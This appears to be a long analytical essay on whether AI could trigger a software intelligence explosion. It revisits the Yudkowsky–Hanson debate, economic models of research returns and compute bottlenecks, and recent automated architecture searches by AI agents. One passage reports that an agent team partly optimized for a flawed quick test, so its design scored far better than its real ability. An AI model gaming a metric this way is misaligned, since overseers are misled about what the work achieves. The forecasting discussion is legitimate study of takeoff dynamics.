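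1a3orn argues that anyone who believed Yudkowsky would have been astonished by the years from 2012 to 2020, when nearly every advance depended on more compute. One commenter replied that researchers' time was the real constraint, because thinking of experiments, writing the code and analyzing the results took longer than training, and companies with enough expertise could usually find the money for chips. The commenter added that learning how to use more compute is itself an algorithmic advance.

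This is a fair objection to treating compute and algorithms as rivals. In *Hard Takeoff*, a December 2008 post, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI already improving itself slowly might take off if it suddenly got thousands of times more computing power. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile until a chain reaction starts. But he also wrote there that software improvements "almost certainly completely dominate hardware" in the evolution of human intelligence, and he expected the same of AI. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was modest until developers gave both far more compute, so he overestimated how much an insight could achieve without that increase.

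Evidence since AlphaGo Zero is mixed on how much AI needs human knowledge. Of the leading programs for two video games, DeepMind's for StarCraft II needed human data to get started, while OpenAI's for Dota 2 learned by playing against itself, with some help from hand-designed rewards. 1a3orn says that both needed human data, which is wrong about the Dota program. Language models are much broader than either program, and they depend on an enormous amount of human writing.

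On the number of insights, 1a3orn cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through hundreds of small things. A commenter thought that most of the improvement came from extra compute, and that the first system to reach a new level is usually full of clumsy fixes that later ones don't need. The commenter predicted that within two or three years a much simpler program would match GPT-4's performance and efficiency, with at most two identifiable insights separating it from GPT-3. Meta's Llama 3.1, a fairly plain transformer, roughly matched GPT-4's performance in 2024. How their efficiency compares is uncertain because OpenAI never published how much compute GPT-4 took.

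In reply, 1a3orn suggested that the question combines several separate questions. Hanson looks right that many people in many places contribute improvements, while Yudkowsky may be right that the finished design will be elegant. Both can be true, because a large community can spend years discovering which parts a simple design needs.

Another reader doubted that anyone could score the debate, writing that if informed people still argue about whether a prediction came true, it may have been closer to astrology than to forecasting. That criticism fits "content matters" and "a few insights", which neither man defined precisely enough to measure. It applies less to Yudkowsky's desktop estimate and his claim that improvements would stay local, because both were clear enough to look wrong later. None of the scored predictions tests whether one AI could outgrow the rest of the world, because no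 AI has yet tried to do so with a large lead.

### Simple, hidden and cheap

Both sides sometimes assume that a simple architecture must also be hard to find and need little compute. A small team that wanted to overtake the world from a basement would need a design that is simple enough for the team to build, hard enough to find that rivals don't have it, and light enough on compute to run on the team's own computers.

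AlphaGo Zero and language models both have simple designs, but neither works well without scale. It is less clear whether their designs were hard to find. The parts of AlphaGo Zero, including tree search, self-play and residual networks, had all been published, but no one combined them successfully before DeepMind did. The transformer also came from known parts, but the automated search of 2015 had found nothing comparable. A simple design can be hard to discover but easy to copy, so it gives its inventor an advantage only until someone publishes it or works it out independently.

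### What they have said since

Hanson still expected powerful AI to take a very long time. Bergal (2019) interviewed him and reported that he thought human-level AI was a century away, or perhaps several. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson put it at about 2150. He recalled that dramatic demonstrations had persuaded him to leave graduate school in 1983 to work on AI, and said similar ones had appeared every decade since 1950. Given how many kinds of work language models can do in 2026, his date now looks far too late. The earlier demonstrations were mostly narrow, so their failure to lead to general AI was poor evidence about systems as broad as language models.

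Hanson's error about the date doesn't mean he was wrong about a foom, though. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later summary in which he still expects the world economy to speed up sometime in the next few centuries, until it doubles every few months or faster. He expects steady growth until then because single innovations are usually tiny compared with the whole economy.

Yudkowsky has become more concerned with hardware. 1a3orn took Yudkowsky's support for an international ban on huge computing clusters as a sign that he had changed his mind about algorithms, since such a ban would encourage researchers to look for better ones. But in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), he and Nate Soares also propose outlawing research into more efficient AI methods, and suggest requiring international monitoring of anyone with more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024. A threshold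 that low makes sense only if better algorithms could eventually make a small computer dangerous. He seems to have kept the idea behind his desktop estimate while accepting that the first powerful systems will need far more hardware.

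## Would more research effort find insights faster?

If AI systems could do AI research, a company could put far more effort into looking for insights than any company does today. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI's computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas the leading companies employ thousands. Those computers can generate about 10¹³ word fragments a day, and AI models have used an average of about 500,000 on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. The estimate assumes that AIs as good as human experts would need no more computing power to run than current ones.

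Ten thousand times as many researchers may not find insights ten thousand times as fast. Many would duplicate one another's work, and the insights that remain may be harder to find. The researchers would also have to share the same chips for their experiments.

### The returns to research effort

Economists study this with a simple model. Let A be software efficiency, the factor by which better methods have cut the compute needed for a given result. Let R be all the research effort so far. If we set both to 1 at the start,

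A = R^r

where r is the returns to research effort. Doubling R multiplies A by 2^r, so it doubles efficiency if r is 1 and quadruples it if r is 2.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so monthly effort grows in proportion to A. We can then work out how long each doubling of A takes:

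1. To double A, the AIs must multiply R by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before.
2. The workforce is twice as large as it was for the doubling before.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before.

If r = 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much work as the last, but twice as many AIs are doing it, so it takes 0.89 times as long. If r = 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much work and 1.19 times as long. The threshold between speeding up and slowing down is r = 1, where the work and the workforce both double and progress continues at a steady exponential rate.

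This threshold also determines whether a lead in software efficiency grows. Suppose two projects have the same chips and share nothing with each other, and one starts with software twice as efficient as the other's. Both follow the same path, with the second always the same number of months behind. If each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, more and more doublings fit into those months, so the leader's advantage grows.

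| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for the leader to gain 1,000-fold (its first doubling = 1) | Lead by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 | 7-fold |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 | 2-fold |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 24.6 | 1.1-fold |

At r = 1.2, the model also predicts that efficiency will become infinite in about nine times the time the first doubling takes, which is impossible. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

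They use a more general version of the model:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here E is current research effort, λ measures how well extra researchers work in parallel, and β measures how quickly the supply of ideas runs down. In this version, r = λ/β. In the simple model, λ is 1, so doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41 percent.

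Two fields can therefore have the same r even if ideas are plentiful in one but its researchers hinder one another, and researchers in the other work well in parallel but use up the ideas quickly. So we can't infer from r alone whether insights are scarce. We also can't infer how large they are, because progress is smooth in the model whether it came from one large insight like the transformer or from hundreds of small refinements.

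### Harder to find, but how much harder?

In most fields, ideas get harder to find. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and three other economists showed that progress in chips, farming and medicine had continued only because research effort kept growing. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

The 18-fold increase in research effort is compatible with an r well above 1, although it sounds like evidence against a foom. It amounts to about four doublings of effort, and the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times over the same four decades, which puts r for chips at about 5. Progress in chips didn't explode, because a million times as many transistors didn't give the industry a million times as many engineers. In the AI scenario, better software does supply more researchers.

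Software seems to follow the same pattern. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites studies suggesting that a fixed number of human researchers would make slower and slower progress. Any lasting acceleration would have to come from AI adding to their effort.

### Estimates of r for AI

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models by comparing growth in efficiency with growth in the number of published papers. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 percent intervals are wide, extending from as low as 0.38 to as high as 3.21 across the three fields. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

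Chan and colleagues calculate how much progress would speed up if these estimates were right and nothing else limited it. They average the estimates for the three fields to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling would take 2^(1.01−1.40) = 0.76 times as long as the last. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas duplicated work should keep the increase below twofold. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites a value of about 0.4 for Stockfish, a chess program with unusually good records of its development. If λ were 0.4 and r stayed the same, each doubling of efficiency would take 0.93 times as long as the last. Progress would then take four and a half years to become ten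 times as fast, and efficiency would have to improve about a billionfold in that time, which may not be possible. So even if r is above 1, acceleration could be too slow to matter much.

Counting papers is also a poor way to measure effort. A count of language papers leaves out the work on vision that produced residual connections. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, based on OpenAI's spending and staff from 2022 to 2025. If progress is steady, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort:

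r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

The 1.1 corresponds to efficiency tripling each year (ln 3 ≈ 1.1). Compute grew at a rate of 1.3 and staff at 0.85, and the weights are their estimated shares of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues made a similar calculation for leading AI companies and got about 1, because efficiency and effort both roughly tripled each year.

Because r is so close to the threshold, corrections to the estimate could change the conclusion. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI now guesses, the same formula gives an r of 2.0. But much of the measured gain came from using the transformer with more and more compute, and a project with a fixed stock of chips wouldn't get that part. Forethought concedes that this could halve r and "very plausibly" prevent a software-driven explosion. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, considered both corrections and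 concluded that such an explosion was less likely than he had thought, though still possible.

It is also unclear what A should measure. Existing estimates of r are based on the cost of training a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running the model. More copies of a weak model also may not help much. Ho and Whitfill remark that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore models improvements in efficiency and capability separately. Greater efficiency gives a company more AI research from the same chips, while greater capability reduces the share of research tasks that only humans can do.

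While humans still do some of the research, effort grows more slowly than A. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, with r at about 1, acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities raised research productivity by 15 percent. They roughly estimate that each point has recently raised it by 9 percent. That estimate is based on a survey that probably overstates the effect, but they think the effect is growing.

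### Ideas have to be tested

A company can make as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips can run, but it can't copy the chips, which it also needs for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to the final training of released models, and most of the rest went to experiments.

Small experiments can make an idea look better or worse than it would be at large scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other ideas work only at large scale. Training GPT-2 on human feedback, or training it to reason, would probably have been a waste of time.

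If AI multiplies research labor while the compute for experiments stays the same, the effect depends on how well labor can replace compute. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute makes up about two thirds of research spending. Under a standard economic assumption, r would then be only a third as large when labor alone increases. All their estimates would fall to between about 0.3 and 0.6, well below the threshold. Even the 2.0 that follows from tenfold annual progress would fall to about 0.7.

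Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily companies can substitute between compute and researchers. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so if compute can easily do researchers' work, companies should have bought much more compute per researcher. The measure is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to compute. An elasticity above 1 means that each can largely replace the other, while zero means that neither can replace the other at all.

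They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would allow an explosion. But larger models may need larger experiments, so they also measured compute by how many experiments it could support at the size of the leading models, and got an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is near zero, extra AI researchers would soon run out of useful work, and an explosion would require conditions under which even a fixed number of humans could produce one.

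We can't tell from the data which of these results is right. There are 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and many of the wages are estimated from sources such as job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that research always used a third as much compute as training, but OpenAI's research in 2024 is estimated to have used nine times as much compute as its training. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't distort the results if the true ratio were constant, but if it changed over the years, the second result in particular could be badly wrong.

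In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of Forethought considers an intermediate case in which labor and compute are mild complements. Unlimited superintelligent labor would then make software progress at most about 30 times as fast. Progress would stop accelerating at that limit, but a year of progress at today's pace would take about twelve days. In the comments, Davidson accepted an objection that even this may be too pessimistic, because the ratio of labor to compute has already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. He thought the objection was weaker if progress depends on the number of experiments near the size of the leading models.

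### What past insights cost

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, approached the question through history. He listed 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute for the experiments in each original paper. These are seven of the architectural ones:

| Innovation | Year | Compute for the published experiments (FLOP) |
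|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| RMSNorm | 2019 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| SwiGLU | 2020 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Rotary positions | 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Grouped-query attention | 2023 | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| DeepSeek's mixture of experts | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Latent attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ |

A single chip that manages 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second could do all the calculation behind the transformer paper in about 28 hours. The experiments on latent attention took about 3,900 times as much compute, but latent attention saved far less training compute than the transformer did. So the compute needed to find an insight is a poor guide to its value. Yudkowsky's team in a basement would have had enough compute to test the transformer, the most valuable insight on the list, but not enough to exploit it.

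Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no compute to develop. Most of the nine are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so nobody had to train a model to check that the results were as good, although testing some of them took a large cluster. Barnett, who works at MIRI, estimates that researchers could have developed about half of the 36 with no more compute than GPT-2's training took, or with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow progress in methods dramatically.

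His totals leave out failed experiments, which could outnumber the successful ones. If only one in twenty projects of the transformer's size had succeeded, each success would have taken 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is still only about 23 days on the same chip. A more serious omission is the later work of confirming that an idea helps large models, which can take much more compute than the original experiments. The list also includes only published innovations, and companies may have secret ones that took more compute to find.

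Among published experiments that used more than negligible compute, the compute grew about 2.5-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that training compute grew four- to fivefold a year, so published experiments have been shrinking relative to the models they are meant to improve. This is evidence against Whitfill and Wu's more pessimistic version, in which experiments have to keep pace with the leading models, but it is weak because the confirming tests are missing.

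### Getting more from each experiment

A better researcher can learn more from the same chips by choosing better experiments. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project calls this skill research taste and expects it to be the main driver of any software-driven explosion. This is close to Yudkowsky's view that talent and method matter more than headcount. The project used the model to test whether AIs' taste would improve faster than ideas got harder to find. With the median settings it wouldn't, and each doubling of AI's speed-up of research would take 20 percent longer than the last if only taste improved. In 38 percent of the simulations, however, the doublings got shorter. The result depends heavily on how quickly taste improves, which the forecasters estimated from how quickly AIs had passed through the human range on other skills.

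AI researchers might also learn to predict large models from small ones. If an experiment a thousandth of the size is just as informative, a company can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu point out that this doesn't remove the bottleneck, because a fixed improvement in extrapolation raises the ceiling only once. Acceleration would continue only if AIs kept getting better at extrapolating. Past attempts have had mixed results. The transformer's steeper scaling curve is visible in tiny models, but Kaplan's mistaken advice about model size also came from extrapolating small experiments.

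Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that better software also makes experiments cheaper. Whitfill and Wu counter that it makes the leading models cheaper to train by the same factor, so developers will train better ones and need to test ideas on those. Both can be right. Testing whether an idea works at today's level of ability will cost a company less each year, but a company that has to test every idea near the limit of what it can build won't save anything.

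Finally, researchers with plenty of labor and few chips could turn to problems that need little compute. The AI Futures Project expects this shift and thinks it might speed up progress. But some of these problems leave limited room for improvement. For example, Cunningham and colleagues note that a program already using half of a chip's capacity can be made at most twice as fast. They also expect AI to help most where checking an answer takes little compute, as in making a finished model run faster, and less with architectures, where checking takes much more. If two steps each take half the compute and AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for one, the total only halves. Progress could then come in a short burst that ends once the other step accounts for most of the compute.

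### Would a shortage of data stop the acceleration?

Forethought argues in a September 2026 paper that a data shortage would slow an explosion without preventing it. Researchers can run more experiments without more text, because they can reuse the same text each time. The lack of superhuman examples and of writing about new architectures would still slow progress, but Forethought expects it to lengthen every doubling by about the same proportion. At r = 1.2, three successive doublings that would have taken 4, 3.6 and 3.2 months might instead take 6, 5.3 and 4.8 months, each still shorter than the one before.

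The argument fails if the handicap grows. At r = 1.2, doublings would stop getting shorter if the difficulty of producing data added 12 percent more time to each doubling than to the one before. Forethought gives reasons to expect a roughly constant handicap, but no measurements.

Forethought also expects AI researchers to find a learning method that needs far fewer examples, which would remove much of the problem. Humans learn from far fewer examples, so such a method is possible, and one developed on computer tasks might work elsewhere, just as the transformer spread from text to images and sound. But such a method would itself be a major architectural insight, so part of Forethought's case depends on the assumption that a much better design exists and can be found.

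## How quickly do AI systems find better architectures?

Programs have searched for better neural networks for over a decade, and AI agents now do it by writing the code for new designs. Their results give some idea of how many useful designs a machine can find and how much those designs help.

### Neural architecture search

In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le trained one neural network to propose designs for another. Many researchers followed with their own methods, and the field became known as neural architecture search. Researchers define a search space, the set of designs the program may consider. The program picks designs from it, estimates how good each one is, and uses the results to choose the next ones. The first searches trained every candidate in full, which would have taken one graphics chip thousands of days. In many later searches all the candidates shared one set of parameters,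 so a search took about as much computation as training a single network.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, compared these methods with random search, which doesn't use the results of one design to choose the next. Their version, which stopped training weak candidates early, matched ENAS, a leading method, on two standard tests. Its best network misclassified 2.85 percent of small pictures, compared with 2.89 percent for ENAS, and the two methods did almost equally well at predicting text. Another method, DARTS, beat this version. But when the random candidates shared parameters too, random search came close to DARTS on pictures and gave the best result of any automated search on text. Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 recent papers that introduced new search methods, and none gave enough information to reproduce its results exactly.

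Random search does well when good designs are common. Sixty random picks have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the best 5 percent of designs (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95), and that is enough if the best 5 percent are about equally good. The people who defined the search spaces had already left out most of the bad designs, along with anything very new. In the space for text networks, each design had eight steps, each applying one of four simple operations. If each step takes its input from one earlier point, there are about 2.6 billion designs (4⁸ × 8!). None of them is a transformer, because attention wasn't one of the operations.

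### ASI-Arch

A language model that writes code doesn't need a fixed list of operations. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, used several language models to build ASI-Arch, a system that looks for better kinds of linear attention. It started from DeltaNet, a design that checks what its memory already holds before correcting it. Each experiment went roughly like this:

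1. A language model read summaries of earlier experiments, along with relevant ideas from a collection of about 100 papers. It then proposed a change to one of the ten best designs so far and wrote the code.
2. Automated checks rejected proposals that repeated earlier ones or had obvious mistakes, such as letting the network see the words it was supposed to predict.
3. The system trained a network with 20 million parameters on a billion word fragments. If the code failed, a debugging agent tried to fix it.
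4. The design got a score that combined its loss, its results on standard tests and another language model's opinion of its quality.
5. A language model analyzed the results and stored its conclusions for later rounds.

ASI-Arch ran 1,773 of these experiments, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues retested about 150 of them at 340 million parameters and called 105 of those state of the art. They then trained five designs at 1.3 billion parameters. The best averaged 52.01 percent on 14 tests, compared with 51.04 for DeltaNet and 51.38 for Mamba2, a strong design by human researchers. An earlier version of the paper was titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, but the best design's gain of 0.97 points over DeltaNet is much smaller than that title suggests.

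Even the 0.97-point lead probably overstates the improvement. The best design beat DeltaNet by 1.52 points on the eight tests that ASI-Arch had used to choose its designs, but by only 0.25 on the other six. Luck may also explain some of the lead, since Gated DeltaNet, which its inventors published as an improvement on DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points *below* DeltaNet in the same comparison. The new designs also processed 18 to 32 percent less text per second than DeltaNet during training. Xu and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, but with equal computing time, DeltaNet could have trained on more.

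The number of state-of-the-art designs rose almost linearly as ASI-Arch ran more experiments, and Xu and colleagues conclude that more compute reliably yields more discoveries. This holds for the number of designs, but each one only had to beat the same older designs, not the ones ASI-Arch had already found. A system could find a hundred variants slightly better than DeltaNet without the last being any better than the first.

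ASI-Arch did find some rules that worked on other kinds of network. Xu and colleagues had it apply what it had learned to three of them, each with 340 million parameters. GLA, the weakest, improved by 2.05 points, Mamba2 by 0.35 and the third by 0.14. Their scores ranged from 45.55 to 47.84 before the changes and from 47.60 to 48.19 afterwards. The rules mostly helped the weakest design catch up, as one would expect if many designs can reach about the same level.

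### Context-First DeltaNet

A year later, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful search. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, they set up a team of 16 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each agent got a profile of about 2,000 words on a different field, such as Bayesian filtering or computer cache design, and kept private notes on its work.

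The team had 80 rounds. In each one, a formula selected an agent, favoring those whose designs had recently done well and those that had taken few turns. The agent proposed a change to GDN2, a recent relative of DeltaNet, and two reviewers could reject it. If they approved, another agent wrote the code. Each training step could take at most 1.2 times as long as GDN2's. Each candidate had about 150 million parameters and was trained with about 1.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The team fully trained and tested 63 designs, using about 10²¹ FLOP in all. That is roughly 25 times what the published experiments on the transformer used, but a single modern chip could still do it in about a month.

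The best design was Context-First DeltaNet. Linear attention stores what it has read in a table of numbers, and GDN2 uses each word's key to look up what the table predicts for that word's value. The new design adds a separate list of numbers, the context vector, which contributes the same amount to every lookup. This is like the intercept in a regression, the part of a prediction that doesn't depend on the inputs. For each word, the network then does the following:

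1. The table and the vector together predict the word's value. Call the error in this prediction δ.
2. The vector changes first, by (c/κ) · δ, where c controls the vector's influence and κ is a scaling factor fairly close to 1.
3. An error of (1 − c²β/κ) · δ remains, where β is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how much the network is erasing.
4. The table changes to reduce the remaining error.

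The new design is a small change to an existing mechanism. In GDN2, the table corrects the whole error, while in the new design the vector corrects a small part of it first. At the start of training, c² is 1/128, so more than 99 percent of the error is left for the table. The team's limits on c and κ keep that share at 84 percent or higher at all times.

Four agents contributed to it. One added the vector, building on a similar idea in a 2026 paper about another kind of attention. A second let the network learn the point from which it measures keys, and a third, a specialist in adaptive filtering, rescaled the corrections to account for that change. The next version updated the table before the vector, which improved text prediction but made reasoning and retrieval worse. A fourth agent noticed the trade-off and had the vector updated first.

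| Test | GDN2, 150 million | New design, 150 million | GDN2, 1.3 billion | New design, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on WikiText (lower is better) | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Perplexity on LAMBADA (lower is better) | 54.74 | 52.33 | 11.22 | 11.04 |
| Common sense | 43.60% | 43.29% | 52.65% | 54.53% |
| Finding facts planted in a text | 25.79% | 29.76% | 66.86% | 67.29% |
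| Finding facts in real documents | – | – | 32.52% | 33.41% |

The new design did better than GDN2 on every measure at 1.3 billion parameters, but most of its advantages were smaller than they had been at the smaller size. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so it is roughly the number of words the model is undecided between. The new design's perplexity on the two collections of text was 3.1 and 4.4 percent lower than GDN2's at the smaller size, and 1.9 and 1.6 percent lower at the larger one. Its lead in finding planted facts fell from 4 points to 0.4. In common sense it went from slightly behind GDN2 to 1.9 points ahead, but over two fifths of that lead came from one of the eight tests, on which GDN2 did unusually badly. Liu and colleagues used only one random seed, so it is hard to tell how much of these differences is luck.

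The agents also partly optimized for a flawed test. To save time, the search used a quick version of the planted-fact test, which gave the model the first fragment of the answer and had it predict each later fragment given the correct ones before it. The new design passed this version 98 percent of the time on one task with texts of about 4,000 fragments. When it had to write the whole answer itself, it succeeded 1 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for GDN2.

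Liu and colleagues then repeated the search with parts of the team's organization removed. They scored each design by its utility, which is its average improvement over GDN2 on three measures, with the improvement on each measure scaled by how much that measure had varied in earlier experiments.

| Team | Best utility | Designs that beat the one they built on |
|---|---|---|
| Full team | 1.04 | 9 of 41 |
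| No profiles of different fields | 0.54 | 12 of 42 |
| No private memory between rounds | 0.56 | 5 of 32 |
| Equal turns for every agent | 0.76 | 15 of 46 |

The full team found the best design late, in round 68, while the team without profiles made no progress after round 22. Liu and colleagues conclude that varied backgrounds, private memory and a good way of choosing who goes next all help. They may be right, but they ran each version only once, so a single lucky design could have decided which team did best. The full team's designs improved on their predecessors 22 percent of the time, less often than those of two of the three reduced teams.

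### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Karpathy tried a much simpler program, autoresearch, in which one agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the model improves. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together, these improvements made a larger model train 11 percent faster.

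About 3 percent of the experiments succeeded, and the average improvement was roughly half a percent (1.11^(1/20) ≈ 1.005). Hanson thinks gains this small make up most progress, and Zhao and colleagues' experiment was too noisy to detect them. Few of the improvements were architectural, though. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) counts two architectural changes among Karpathy's reported results and describes the rest as routine tuning.

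Tuning doesn't need a language model. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) gave several methods 24 hours each on Karpathy's problem, starting from a loss of 0.991 bits per byte of text. An older statistical method that could only adjust 14 numbers, such as the network's depth and learning rates, lowered the loss to 0.9768. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6, which could rewrite the whole program, reached 0.9770, so the freedom to invent a new architecture brought no measurable benefit here. Agents that had to choose the same 14 numbers did worse than both, and some lost to random search. For two of the methods based on language models, about half or more of the attempts failed because the proposed network didn't fit in the chip's memory, compared with 11 percent for the statistical method. The best results came from combining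 a language model with a statistical method.

Chen and colleagues tested newer agents on a broader version of the problem. They set nine goals, such as using the fewest parameters or the least memory while keeping the loss below a fixed limit. Each search got 100 ten-minute experiments. The statistical method now did worst, because it could only change settings and many of these goals need a different structure. Agents running Claude Opus 5 cut the model from 50 million parameters to 13 million and its training memory from 44 gigabytes to less than half a gigabyte, though the limit allowed the loss to rise slightly.

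Their results also cast doubt on the value of elaborate teams of agents. A single agent that tried one change at a time came second overall with both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. One system of cooperating agents came first with Opus 5 but fifth out of six with GPT-6 Astra.

The searches produced 32 findings, most of which resemble published work. For instance, to save parameters, the agents stored one layer and ran it eight times, with a learned adjustment for each pass. Researchers had tried reusing layers in 2018, and others published a similar adjustment in 2026.

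Chen and colleagues then gave an agent the whole collection of findings and asked for the best model it could train in an hour. With equal compute, its design lowered the training loss from 2.617 to 2.544. If loss falls with compute at the rate Gundlach and colleagues measured for modern transformers, and the irreducible loss is between 1.5 and 1.9, getting the same improvement from compute alone would take two to three times as much. That would be a large gain for a collection of small changes. But the agent could also adjust the optimizer and the training schedule, and it had searched specifically for a design that does well in an hour, while the baseline program came from a testbed built for much shorter runs.

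Designs that win after a short training run can lose after a longer one. Chen and colleagues took six designs that had won with ten minutes of training and trained them for an hour. Several stayed ahead of the original program for about 45 minutes, but all six finished behind it. In two of them, the agents had set the learning rate to fall almost to zero within half an hour, so the models stopped learning. The fault there was in the learning rate setting rather than the architecture, but short runs can't distinguish the two.

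### Redesigning a network while it trains

All these systems train a network, look at the result and start again. In *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (November 2026), the company doubleAI reports on its own agent, which instead changes the network during training. The agent examines the network's internal numbers to find what the network is failing to learn, writes a short program to supply what is missing, and inserts the program as a new layer. Ordinary training then determines how much the network relies on that layer.

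In one experiment, the company trained a transformer to carry out textbook algorithms. The transformer handled the input sizes it had seen in training but often failed on sizes in between, even after twice as much training. The agent's layers raised accuracy on the in-between sizes from 33 to 79 percent. Unlike a program, which applies the same rule to inputs of any size, a network may learn a shortcut that works only on familiar examples.

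The company also let DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash redesign itself. The model added a layer that reads its internal state, and its accuracy on two 2026 mathematics competitions rose from 64 to 71 percent. Such competitions have only a few dozen problems, so a gain of seven points amounts to a handful of extra correct answers.

This is the least conventional of the recent designs, but its layers may not count as architectural insights in Hanson's sense. A layer that an agent writes to fix one failure on one set of tasks may be closer to content, like a rule Lenat's staff might have written for Cyc. The more general idea is to have an agent diagnose a network and repair it as it learns. If that works in large models and on many subjects, it would improve how a system learns, and an AI could apply it repeatedly.

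### Variants or new principles?

Apart from doubleAI's layers, the agents' discoveries are variants of known designs. ASI-Arch's best networks mostly combine several existing memory paths and add gates to choose between them. Xu and colleagues had a language model trace where the ideas came from. In the 105 best designs, it attributed 49 percent to published papers, 45 percent to the system's own experiments and less than 7 percent to original thought. Original ideas were slightly more common in the other designs, at about 10 percent. A language model's judgment of originality is only a rough guide, but this one is consistent with how the best networks are built.

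Most human proposals are variants too, as the transformer's history shows, but the transformer's gain was still equivalent to using hundreds of times as much compute. No reported gain from these searches comes close to that.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how an agent gets stuck. The agent worked for ten weeks on an unusual image-recognition network, in which attention compares visual features with one another instead of comparing parts of the picture. Its first idea raised accuracy by 21 points, about 80 percent of its total gain on the first set of pictures. The idea was to add a component that nearly every transformer has but the starting design lacked. When the agent later tried removing that component from its much improved network, accuracy fell by about one point. The same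 idea can therefore seem very important or minor, depending on what the network already contains.

After a while the agent ran out of useful adjustments, and it didn't change its approach until people gave it access to research papers and allowed it to make bigger changes. Near the end, it wrote in its notes that it should switch to a fundamentally different kind of operation, then proposed another small variation. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of this caution to their own rules, which made the agent discard any change that didn't improve the results immediately. Like evolution in Yudkowsky's account, it could never develop an idea that needed several steps before it produced an improvement.

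The searches also differ greatly in how often they succeed, largely because they use different definitions of success.

| Search | Changes tried | Share that succeeded | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI-Arch | 1,773 | 76% | Beating DeltaNet in a very small model |
| Safdar and Saadeldin, first pictures | 67 | 36–38% | Beating the best design so far |
| Liu and colleagues | 41 | 22% | Beating the design it built on |
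| Safdar and Saadeldin, ImageNet | 18 | 12% | Beating the best design so far |
| Autoresearch | 700 | 3% | Improving an already well-tuned model |

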